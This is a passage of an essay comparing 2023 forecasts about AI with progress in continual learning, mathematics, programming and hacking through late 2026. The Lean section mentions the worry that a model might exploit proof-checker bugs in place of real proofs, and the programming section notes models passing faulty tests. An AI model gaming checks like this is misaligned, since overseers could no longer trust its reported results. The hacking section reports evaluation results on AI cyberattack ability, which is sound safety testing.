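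Another approach has the model write its own training material. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model read a passage, write notes on its implications and train on the notes. They used reinforcement learning to reward notes that led to better answers when the passage was no longer in view. The model answered 33.5% of questions correctly after training on the passage alone, and 47% after training on the passage and its own notes. It still forgot some of what it had learned from earlier passages as it trained on later ones.

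*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train what a model picks up from its context into its weights. One copy of the model sees a worked example and teaches another copy to give similar answers without seeing the example. The method let a model learn several skills in a row with much less forgetting than fine-tuning. In robotics, a group at New York University has built a model of a robot's surroundings that adjusts during planning when something behaves unexpectedly, according to NYU Center for Data Science's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026).

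All of this work concerns one model learning from fairly clean material, so it doesn't test whether a million copies can pool messy experience from real jobs, which the 2023 projection depends on.

### How much the gap matters

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, made the best-known case that learning from experience matters a great deal. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he wrote that he had spent a long time trying to get models to help with his work, such as rewriting transcripts and picking clips. He found that they did a passable job on the first try but didn't improve with practice the way an employee would. He compared this to teaching the saxophone to a series of students, each of whom plays once and leaves written notes for the next, and said that no notes would be good enough. He guessed that models would learn on the job as well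 as people do by about 2032. After that he expected rapid change because, as Hinton argued, copies doing different jobs throughout the economy could combine what they had learned.

Dario Amodei took the opposite view in a February 2026 interview with Patel. He thought continual learning would help but that models might not need it, because broad training and long contexts together might be enough for most of the economic value. A model can read a whole codebase before it starts, and a million tokens is as much as a person takes in over days or weeks.

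Progress since then has supported Amodei's view in areas where models can practice in advance during training. In mathematics, they went from competition problems to major open problems without learning anything lasting on the job. The evidence is more favorable to Patel on ordinary office work, which was the subject of his complaint. Models still fell short when Epoch AI tried them on its own staff's tasks in November, though the trial didn't isolate the reason.

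Frequent retraining also helps more with problems many users share than with knowledge specific to one firm. If a million programmers run into the same weakness, the developer can fix it in the next release, perhaps two months later. But what an employee learns about one firm's clients, habits and unwritten rules would help few other users, and the firm usually doesn't want it in a shared model. For that kind of learning, either the notes have to be good enough or each firm needs its own model that can keep learning.

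## Mathematics

Steinhardt expected models to take over more of mathematics than of any other field, because it needs no experiments and proofs can be checked. He estimated that the United States has only 3,000 mathematicians and thought GPT-2030 could produce ten times their annual output every few days.

He concluded that it could "automate almost all mathematics research". His prediction about proving theorems has already come true with the models of 2026, but this claim goes further because research also includes deciding what to prove.

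### Forecasts and contest results

Steinhardt took two milestones from Metaculus. Its forecasters expected a score of 92% on the MATH benchmark by 2025 and gave 2028 as the median year for an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for secondary school students.

OpenAI's o1 scored 94.8% on MATH in September 2024, and the benchmark soon became too easy to separate good models from better ones. Scores had been rising by more than 30 points a year, and extending that trend from Minerva's 50% in June 2022 would have given a forecast of 92% by the end of 2023, which was too early. The Metaculus forecasters allowed for some slowing, and their forecast was within three points.

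Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, three years before the median forecast, though none solved the sixth and hardest problem. In July 2026, several systems scored a perfect 42 out of 42, according to Planned Obsolescence. Steinhardt had listed translating ordinary mathematics into a language that computers can check as one of the easy improvements still to come. Google DeepMind's 2024 system worked that way and won silver, but the gold-medal models of 2025 wrote their proofs in ordinary prose.

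The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, produced much worse forecasts. The AI specialists' median date for an Olympiad gold was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2035. The institute graded the tournament's short-term questions in 2025 and found that the specialists had given a gold medal by then an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. The two groups had given the MATH score that models actually reached chances of about 21% and 9%, respectively. Both groups made their forecasts before ChatGPT came out, so they had less evidence than Metaculus forecasters did in mid-2023. The superforecasters did worse than the specialists on these AI questions but were about as accurate across all the questions the institute could grade.

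Forecasts over a single year did better at first. Epoch AI analyzed a survey in which 421 people predicted the best score at the end of 2025 on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems. The best score was 2% when the survey opened and rose to 24% soon afterwards with OpenAI's o3. The median forecast was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. In January 2026, Planned Obsolescence gave AI an 80% chance of solving the hardest Olympiad problem that year. By August, it judged AI's progress in mathematics as a whole to be well ahead of the January predictions.

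### From contests to open problems

A contest problem is known to have a short solution, but nobody knows how long the proof of an open problem is or whether the statement is even true. Early in 2026, in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, the University of Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt still called an Olympiad gold a good baseline for what frontier models could do.

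That February, a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to use their models to answer ten research-level questions, which mathematicians had chosen as unlikely to be in the training data. The models solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

On May 20, OpenAI announced a counterexample to a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős. Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that this number grows only slightly faster than n. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) singles out the problem because it is simple to explain and mathematically deep.

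By the start of August, OpenAI had ten more results, on problems where no one had made progress on the main question for at least a decade. It said each cost under $2,000. As Willison noted, it didn't disclose how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

### Checking proofs in Lean

Many of these results came with a version in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) dates Lean to 2013 and says its main benefit is that mathematicians don't have to recheck their work by hand.

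A Lean proof defines the objects involved, states the theorem, and then justifies each step with a rule of logic, a definition or an earlier theorem. For example, a proof of "A and B" consists of a proof of A and a proof of B, while a proof of "if A, then B" is a method for turning any proof of A into a proof of B. A small program called the kernel checks the finished proof and rejects it if any step doesn't follow. The check is the same whether a person or a model wrote the proof, and nobody has to understand the argument for it to pass. New proofs can use the thousands of standard definitions and theorems in Mathlib, a shared library.

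The kernel cannot check that the formal statement means what people think it means. If someone accidentally defined "prime" so that no number qualified, Lean would accept a proof that every prime is even. Eight days before the largest test of the system so far, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard posted four questions to ask about any Lean proof. Does the theorem as written in Lean mean the same as the theorem in ordinary language? Does the code compile? Is the advertised theorem the one it actually proves? And does the proof depend on a kernel bug? *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes these questions.

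On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, says that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line, which limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spaced. Alpöge published the proof only as 17 million lines of Lean code.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Mathlib already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same output. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proved exactly matched Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof.

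Two of those checkers come with proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem. Joachim Breitner had just finished one of these proofs. AI models had become very good at finding bugs, and during 2026 they found several in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Some people worried that a model might exploit such a bug instead of doing the mathematics. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he has not seen an agent try this without being asked to.

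A proof of this size would have been nearly impossible to check by hand. Alpöge said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Even at two minutes a page, which is far too fast for reading mathematics, one person would need over four working years to read them.

### The Navier–Stokes run

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems is to determine whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth or can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that it can blow up when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which the official statement of the problem allows. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to *Why would you ruin your career?*, a Live Science article from that month.

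Multiplying agents by hours gives 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 agent-years of continuous work. That equals 440 working years of 2,000 hours each, roughly what Steinhardt's 3,000 American mathematicians put in over eight weeks. The agents' writing was probably also faster than human thought. If each agent had written without pause at the speed of GPT-6 Astra, about eight times the human rate, together they would have produced some 800 human-years of text. This is an upper estimate, because agents also wait for tools and for one another.

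Even so, the 800 human-years it took to solve a Millennium Prize problem is less than a two-thousandth of the 1.8 million that Steinhardt expected GPT-2030's training computation to be able to supply.

The credit is in dispute. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on the problem with Alpöge, following a program that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started. According to a blog post on bubbles.town, Buckmaster wrote publicly about this progress, and about his dealings with OpenAI, hours before the company's announcement. He and Alpöge had proofs of three related results, all checked in Lean, and were holding back a fourth until its check was finished.

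According to Live Science, Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about the unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen the work. Buckmaster had also used the company's coding tool during the preceding two months, and OpenAI says his prompts could not have influenced its model.

Nobody disputes that OpenAI's agents completed the proof, but whether they found the method themselves affects what the 100 agent-years measure. If they began with a promising method that people had found, the figure covers only the work of carrying it out. Otherwise, it also includes the search for an idea, which is usually the harder part of research.

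On November 20, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a proof, also produced with a great deal of help from AI, that a fluid can blow up even with no outside force. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) calls this result stronger than OpenAI's and notes that the Riemann proof, released the same day, overshadowed it.

### VP ≠ VNP

The answer to a question that Leslie Valiant posed in 1979, about how much arithmetic certain formulas require, came three days later. The permanent of a square table of numbers is a sum of products. Each product multiplies one entry from each row, with no two entries from the same column, and the sum includes every possible choice of entries. The determinant, which students learn in linear algebra, is the same sum with a minus sign in front of half the products.

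A 3 × 3 table containing the numbers 1 to 9 in order has six products. In *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*, Gil (2026) uses them to calculate a permanent of 450 and a determinant of 0. A 20 × 20 table has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products, too many to add one by one. Shortcuts reduce the work of finding its determinant to several thousand operations. According to Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026), the work of finding a permanent keeps doubling as the table grows, even with the best known method of adding and multiplying.

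VP is the class of formulas that a computer can evaluate using a number of additions and multiplications that grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. The formulas' degree must be similarly limited. VNP is the class of formulas that, like the permanent, add up a possibly enormous number of cases, each easy to calculate. Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no shortcut like the one for determinants. If he is right, the two classes are different.

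Anthropic published a proof that VP ≠ VNP late on November 23. One of its internal research models had found the argument, written the 70-page paper and translated it into about 73,000 lines of Lean, according to *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI released its own proof about four hours later. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, reports that the two proofs share some ideas but differ at several key steps.

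The companies may have coordinated or hurried their releases, so the four-hour gap between them isn't very informative. But two labs solved a 47-year-old problem in partly different ways, which suggests that the ability doesn't depend on one unusual model. The proof is also less than 0.5% as long as the Riemann proof in Lean, and people can read it as they would any other proof.

The result does not settle the more famous question of whether P equals NP, or whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Ordinary computers can add and multiply, but they can also manipulate individual bits. If P did equal NP, Gil explains, some trick with bits would have to compute permanents faster than arithmetic can. Tom Gur of Cambridge said the proof goes far beyond the techniques mathematicians had before, while Varun Kanade of Oxford thought P versus NP would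 still require new techniques.

### How many problems models have solved

OpenAI's release of October 6 is better evidence of breadth than a few famous proofs, which could reflect a large effort on a few carefully chosen targets. The company had put about 4,000 open problems to an unreleased model, and it released 722 manuscripts on 372 of them, a success rate of 9%. OpenAI says almost all of the results came from one agent and one prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

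According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three papers and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for new mathematics.

Each result took about three hours of computing on average, and the paper very roughly estimates that this used 1 million to 20 million tokens and cost $100 to $1,000. At the human rate, those tokens equal 33 to 670 hours of thought, or four working days to four months. If failed attempts used as much computing as successful ones, each success cost about $1,100 to $11,000, and all 4,000 attempts together took 1.4 agent-years. The Navier–Stokes proof took about 70 times that amount.

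The most striking result in the release did not come from the standard procedure, according to OpenAI. In 199 pages, the model proved that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Under the Riemann hypothesis, all the nontrivial zeros have real part exactly 1/2. The result limits the difference between the number of primes below x and its predicted value to roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10¹⁶, this limit is about 10¹⁴, compared with about 10⁸ under the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge proved six weeks later.

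OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems itself, so its success rate may not apply to mathematics as a whole. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) instead ranked open problems by how often research papers mention them, using a list that no AI company had drawn up. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when no single year had more than four.

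The count includes problems that people solved with heavy help from AI, so it measures how fast mathematics is moving rather than how much models do alone. Ranking by mentions also favors problems with a name and a precise statement, which are the easiest to give to a model. Neither point comes close to explaining the jump from four problems a year to 32 in six months.

djbinder also tested the suspicion that AI mainly finds counterexamples, which might require more searching than insight. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. Leech and colleagues found nearly the same share, 21%, in OpenAI's release.

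### The combinatorics bet

Steinhardt gave GPT-2030 a 50% chance of proving more of five random theorems from the *Electronic Journal of Combinatorics* than the median San Diego mathematics professor, and proving them faster. Nobody seems to have held this contest, but the First Proof results allow a rough estimate. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of proving each theorem. If the median professor proves one of the five, the model has a 91% chance of proving more. If the median professor proves two, the chance is 68%. The median professor would probably prove few, because most of the faculty don't specialize in combinatorics.

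First Proof entrants had some human help, so 60% may be too high for the models of February 2026. It is probably too low for December's models, which have solved problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. Speed would hardly be an obstacle for a model that needs three hours. A fair contest would have to use theorems too recent to be in the model's training data, but Steinhardt would now be a strong favorite to win it, more than three years early.

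### Choosing problems and building theories

All the results above began with a question that people had already stated. *Mathematics in the Dark Forest* (Anderson, 2026) describes, with some irony, a new way of working in which someone finds an open problem that a respected mathematician cared enough about to write down, pastes it into a model, adds some encouragement and waits an hour or two. Mathematicians used to spend that time working through examples, discovering why their guesses were wrong and looking for the right definitions. Someone has already done much of this work by the time a problem is on a list of open problems.

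That groundwork can be most of the achievement. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) recalls that the proof of his second-best theorem takes only a few pages once the preliminaries are right. A model given the finished definitions could presumably have proved it quickly, but someone had to devise those definitions first.

Steinhardt's reasons for expecting models to advance first in mathematics apply much better to proofs than to choosing definitions and deciding what to study. Programs such as Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that the definitions are worth having. Developers also train reasoning models on answers that a program can check, and they have no comparable way to train good judgment about what to study.

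Proving and inventing overlap, however. OpenAI's paper on the zeta function contains a new sieve, a tool for counting primes, and four other papers in the release cite it. The company's proof about which equations have solutions in fractions relies on two other new theorems from the same release. Much of what good mathematicians do is apply ideas in unexpected areas. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes finding one of his favorite techniques in the model's solutions to two unrelated problems, and he calls the solutions deeply creative.

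Alpöge worked with Claude for months on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he steered the search from a simpler setting toward one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Most mathematicians could not have given that kind of direction, so the proof is poor evidence that people no longer contribute at the frontier, and better evidence that fewer of them do.

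Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton object to counting proofs as research. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that a theorem becomes knowledge only after people have read, criticized and reused it. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) call OpenAI's release industrial pollution because its hundreds of dense papers use up the limited attention of the people who would have to understand them. If each of the 722 manuscripts took one expert a month to absorb, the full set would take about 60 years of expert time.

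Their description of the proofs as unreadable is too sweeping. Human experts had already worked through the zeta function proof by October 19, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). But that was the most exciting paper of the batch, and people may take much longer to read the lesser results. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects mathematicians to do all sorts of new things with the ideas in these papers once they understand them. He adds that people could also leave the understanding to AI, if they were happy to.

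Steinhardt was therefore right that models would outcompete most professional mathematicians at proving stated theorems, but his claim about "almost all" of mathematics research remains unproved. The evidence against it is weak, because companies have mostly given their models famous problems, where success is easy to recognize. The natural test would be whether mathematicians build on a definition or conjecture that a model came up with. Mathematicians often take a decade to do that with human theories, so the answer may not be clear by 2030.

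## Programming

Steinhardt expected GPT-2030 to be superhuman at coding. Superhuman coding could mean winning programming contests, making a specified change to an existing program, or taking charge of a whole software project. Nearly all of his evidence in 2023 came from contest-style puzzles, the tasks on which models have since done best.

### LeetCode and Codeforces

Steinhardt wrote that GPT-4 beat a strong human baseline on problems from LeetCode, a website where programmers practice for job interviews. The problems were posted after GPT-4's training data ended. The result came from Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft. GPT-4 solved 38% of the problems on its first attempt, the same share as the site's human users. It beat them only when it had five attempts, solving 53%.

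Codeforces runs live contests with harder problems, and GPT-4's rating there was in the bottom 5%. AlphaCode, a DeepMind system from 2022, did much better, with an average rank within the top 54.3% of more than 5,000 contestants, according to *An Empirical Evaluation of Competitive Programming AI* (2022). AlphaCode could write millions of programs for one problem, according to *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022). It discarded those that failed the examples in the problem statement, grouped the rest by behavior, and submitted at most ten.

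Forecasters on Metaculus gave an AI a 1% chance of winning a coding contest on Codeforces in 2024, and none won (RyanBeck, 2024, *Will an AI win a coding contest on Codeforces in 2024?*).

### APPS and the 80% question

Steinhardt's only dated forecast for coding concerned APPS, a benchmark he had helped to create. *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) describes 10,000 problems collected from sites such as Codeforces and Kattis and sorted into three levels. An introductory problem might ask for the number of vowels in a string, while competition problems are as hard as those in the leading school and university contests. The model reads a description, typically about 300 words long, and writes a Python program, which is run on an average of 21 test cases. Under the strict measure, which requires a program to pass every test case, the best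 model of 2021 solved 3.9% of the introductory problems and none of the competition problems.

By 2023, AlphaCode had solved 7.8% of the competition problems, and Parsel, a system that splits a problem into small functions and has a model write each one, had solved 25.5%. The median Metaculus forecast for reaching 80% was 2027, and Steinhardt thought that score would beat all but the very best people. Models were further from 80% than these scores imply, because the Metaculus question counts only success on the first try, while AlphaCode got its 7.8% by writing 50,000 programs per problem and submitting five.

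The question may never be cleanly resolved. Metaculus posed it in 2021 and still listed it as open in July 2025, with a median forecast of April 2027. By October the median had moved to May 2027, although models had by then done extremely well in much harder contests. In 2022 Metaculus opened a companion question about the introductory problems. It was due to resolve at the end of 2025 but was still unresolved in June 2026.

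The likely reason is that researchers stopped running their best models on APPS. *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025), a survey, lists a top competition-level score of 23.3%, achieved by a GPT-4 system. Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, lists a best first-try score of 38%. These scores are almost no evidence of what the models of 2026 can do.

High scores on APPS were also hard to trust because its tests were too weak to reject some wrong programs. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* reports a check of one accepted program for each of 50 problems that a small model had apparently solved, and about 60% of the programs were wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues had put the error rate below 1% for problems with two or three tests, but they divided the number of wrong programs by all such problems, including the many that the model failed. Nine of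 the 18 programs that passed were wrong. A model that gets only one try has fewer chances to pass with a wrong program, so weak tests are a less serious problem for the Metaculus question. The APPS problems and more than 230,000 human solutions have also been public since 2021, so a new model could have seen them in training.

Newer tests use more recent or harder problems. On *OJBench* (2025), almost all models without reasoning training solved none of the hardest problems, and the very large DeepSeek-V3 solved 3.74% of them. Reasoning models did far better, which fits the wider evidence that scale alone would not have produced this much progress in contest programming.

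### Winning contests

By December 2024, OpenAI's o3 had a Codeforces rating that fewer than 200 people in the world could match. A more public test came in September 2025 at the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), where university teams of three share one computer and have five hours to solve 12 problems. OpenAI's entry solved all 12, and the best human team solved 11. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10, which would have placed it second among the human teams.

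The models competed unofficially. Gemini competed online, starting ten minutes after the students and with the same time limit. According to company statements collected by Willison (2025), OpenAI used GPT-5 and an experimental reasoning model to write solutions, and the experimental model chose which to submit. GPT-5 solved 11 of the problems, and the experimental model solved the hardest one on its ninth submission. OpenAI had not trained either model specifically for the contest. Willison adds that the models could run their code in a sandbox but had no internet access. The companies did not say how much computation they used, so the results cannot be compared at equal cost.

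OpenAI's first submissions were correct on 11 of 12 problems, or 92%. Metaculus forecasters had expected models to take until 2027 to reach 80% on APPS, where the problems are mostly easier. OpenAI's submissions were chosen from many drafts, so they were not quite first tries, but models clearly had the ability that the APPS question was meant to track at least a year earlier than forecast.

People stayed ahead of AI slightly longer in programming contests without a single right answer. In the heuristic division of the AtCoder World Tour Finals in July 2025, contestants had ten hours to write the best program they could for one optimization problem. Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer and former OpenAI employee, won, beating a second-place OpenAI model by about 9.5%. In January 2026, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced that its agent had won one of AtCoder's regular heuristic contests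 against about 800 entrants, with computing costs of about $1,300.

"Superhuman" is already a fair description of language models in programming contests. But contest problems are unusually convenient, because the problem statement contains everything the programmer needs to know, hidden tests determine whether the answer is right, and nobody has to maintain the program afterwards.

### Changing an existing program

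SWE-bench, which researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago released in October 2023, is closer to paid work. In each task, the model gets the code of a real Python project on GitHub from before a bug was fixed, along with the bug report, and has to write a patch. The patch succeeds if the tests that failed because of the bug now pass and the tests that passed before still pass. The best model at release, Claude 2, solved about 2% of the tasks.

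Some SWE-bench tasks were impossible as stated because the issue description left out details that the tests required. In August 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 of the better tasks, selected after programmers had screened them. The scores that developers reported for their own models quickly approached the maximum.

| Date | Model | Solved on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
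| August 2024 | GPT-4o | 33% |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49% |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 75% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 81% |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 94% |

OpenAI gave up on the benchmark in February 2026. It had examined 138 tasks that its models often failed and found that at least 59% of them, about 82 tasks or a sixth of the benchmark, had faulty tests, many of which rejected working patches. Claude Mythos Preview failed only about 30 tasks, so it must have passed at least 50 of the faulty ones. It may have guessed what the tests required, or it may have seen the original fixes, which have been public for years. In either case, the last ten points or so are a poor measure of programming skill.

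Harder tests have replaced it. Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro uses longer tasks that typically require changes to several files. The best models solved about 23% when it came out in September 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview solved 78% seven months later. Other tests include languages besides Python. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Multi-SWE-bench* page covers 2,078 tasks in eight languages, including Java, Rust and C++. *Google's 77.9% Agent Win vs. NVIDIA's Safety Push* (Cross, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 77.9% on DeepSWE v1.1, a test of autonomous coding, in October 2026, but that Artificial Analysis still ranked the model several points behind two Claude models on general ability.

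### Patches that pass the tests but fail review

For a study published in March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three projects in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark to review 296 patches written by AI. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests. Some patches broke other parts of the program or did not really fix the bug, while others were correct but badly written.

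Reviewers are inconsistent, so METR also gave them human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The reviewers approved only 68% of these. After METR adjusted for this, the models' success rate was still about 24 percentage points lower under human review than under the automatic tests.

The study tested models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones probably write cleaner code. It also gave each model only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would revise after reading the reviewer's comments. The finding is therefore better evidence about the benchmark than about the limits of the models. Anyone who took a score of 80% to mean that a model could do 80% of a programmer's tasks would have been badly misled.

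### Whether developers work faster

METR's best-known experiment found that AI made programmers slower. In the first half of 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in large open-source projects that they had contributed to for an average of five years. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. They took 19% longer on those tasks, mostly using the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

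The slowdown finding is now out of date, because it concerned early tools and people who already knew their code extremely well. The misjudgment matters more, because much of what companies and programmers report about AI's benefits is based on impressions.

METR began a second round in August 2025 and reported the results in February 2026. Developers from the first study now finished tasks 18% faster with AI, with an uncertainty range from 38% faster to 9% slower. New recruits were 4% faster, and their range also included zero. These estimates are probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay, and 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without it. The tasks where AI would have helped most were therefore the most likely to be missing. METR concluded that it needed a different design, since this kind of trial depends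 on people being willing to work without AI.

### Running a software project

AI companies often cite the share of their code that AI writes. According to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, AI wrote more than 25% of the company's new code in October 2024, about 50% a year later, and 75% in April 2026. Anthropic said in January 2026 that AI wrote 70% to 90% of its code.

The share of code written by AI doesn't show how much responsibility AI had for it. If a programmer describes a change in two sentences, lets a model write 500 lines, rejects the design and asks for another, AI has written all of the code but the programmer has made most of the decisions. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives a more useful measure, the share of code changes that still needed a human to steer or contribute. This was about 88%, although AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production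 code by October 2026. Humans may also have chosen the work for the other 12%.

OpenAI's figures from November are similarly mixed. Its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. When monitoring training runs, they got 79% of checks right, but they failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the software that runs finished models. Some researchers nonetheless used up to $23,000 worth of coding agents in a day, about two months' pay for a typical American programmer, which suggests they found the agents useful. OpenAI still described humans as central to the work. Agents are worse at inventing new methods than at writing code. In a test by Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, they achieved at most 15% of the improvement from a training technique designed by humans.

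AI agents' success on a programming project seems to depend less on its size than on whether a computer can check the result. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes agents that complete very large projects because they can repeatedly test their work and fix their mistakes. They can also improve the tests as they go. Without such checks, they make poor judgments or silly errors and often fail to recognize them.

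This supports Steinhardt's condition that a task should break down into reliable steps or come with automatic feedback. Copying the behavior of an existing program meets the condition almost perfectly, because the copy's output can be checked automatically against the original's. Much of the work of running a project doesn't meet it, such as deciding whether a feature is worth maintaining for ten years or whether to turn down a change that some users want.

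## Hacking

Steinhardt expected GPT-2030 to be superhuman at hacking as well as coding, and considered cyberattacks the most direct way to misuse it. He thought hacking would improve along with programming, because someone who can write good code can also learn to find mistakes in it. A model can also keep searching a large program for mistakes longer than a person would. People had already used ChatGPT to write malicious software by 2023.

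### The argument and its missing number

An attack on a computer system usually requires a flaw that lets someone do what the program should prevent (a vulnerability) and code that takes advantage of it (an exploit). Since an exploit's success is easy to check, Steinhardt thought a model could practice on open-source programs and become very good at hacking before attacking real targets. Those attacks would take longer because the model would have to interact with the targets, but he did not expect this to slow it much. With many copies running, GPT-2030 could then carry out sophisticated attacks on large numbers of targets at once.

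He gave a date for a coding benchmark and described an exact bet on mathematics, but he did neither for hacking. The closest published standard is the "Critical" level of cyber capability in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous abilities. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working exploits for them without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. Very few people could do either, so a model at this level would reasonably count as superhuman.

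The prediction of mass attacks needs a separate test. It would come true if attackers used models to break into many well-defended organizations at once, with little human effort.

### What controlled tests have found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. Its simpler tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a small system and retrieve hidden text. Models completed just over 10% of the apprentice-level challenges in early 2024 and about half by the time of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. No model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025, but a year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed 73% of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. People enter similar contests, so their results can be roughly compared with those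 of models. In one of the hardest contests of 2025, GPT-5 finished 25th, just behind the team ranked third in the world and just ahead of the team ranked seventh.

AISI also estimates the length of the tasks that models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long an expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by February 2026 the estimated doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year.

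Progress soon looked faster than even the February estimate. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, could handle 16-minute tasks. At the doubling rate estimated in February, models would have needed almost two more years to reach eight hours. About seven months after Sonnet 4.5, Claude Mythos Preview reliably completed all six of AISI's tasks that take experts more than eight hours, and GPT-5.5 reliably completed five. The sample is small and its longest task takes 12 hours, so AISI could not determine the upper limit of either model's abilities.

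Capture-the-flag challenges test one skill at a time, while a real attack links many steps across several machines. AISI therefore builds simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges.

| Date | Range | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones, a weakly defended company network | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| By May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
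| By May 2026 | Cooling Tower, an industrial system | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| November 2026 | Zero Energy, a hardened company network | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The Last Ones has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. It has no active defenders, and its designers built in a route for the attacker to find. Zero Energy, which took five months to build, has much stronger protection and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI's chief executive had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer.

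The attacks were also cheap. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50. At the median price, $1 million would pay for nearly 6,000 runs.

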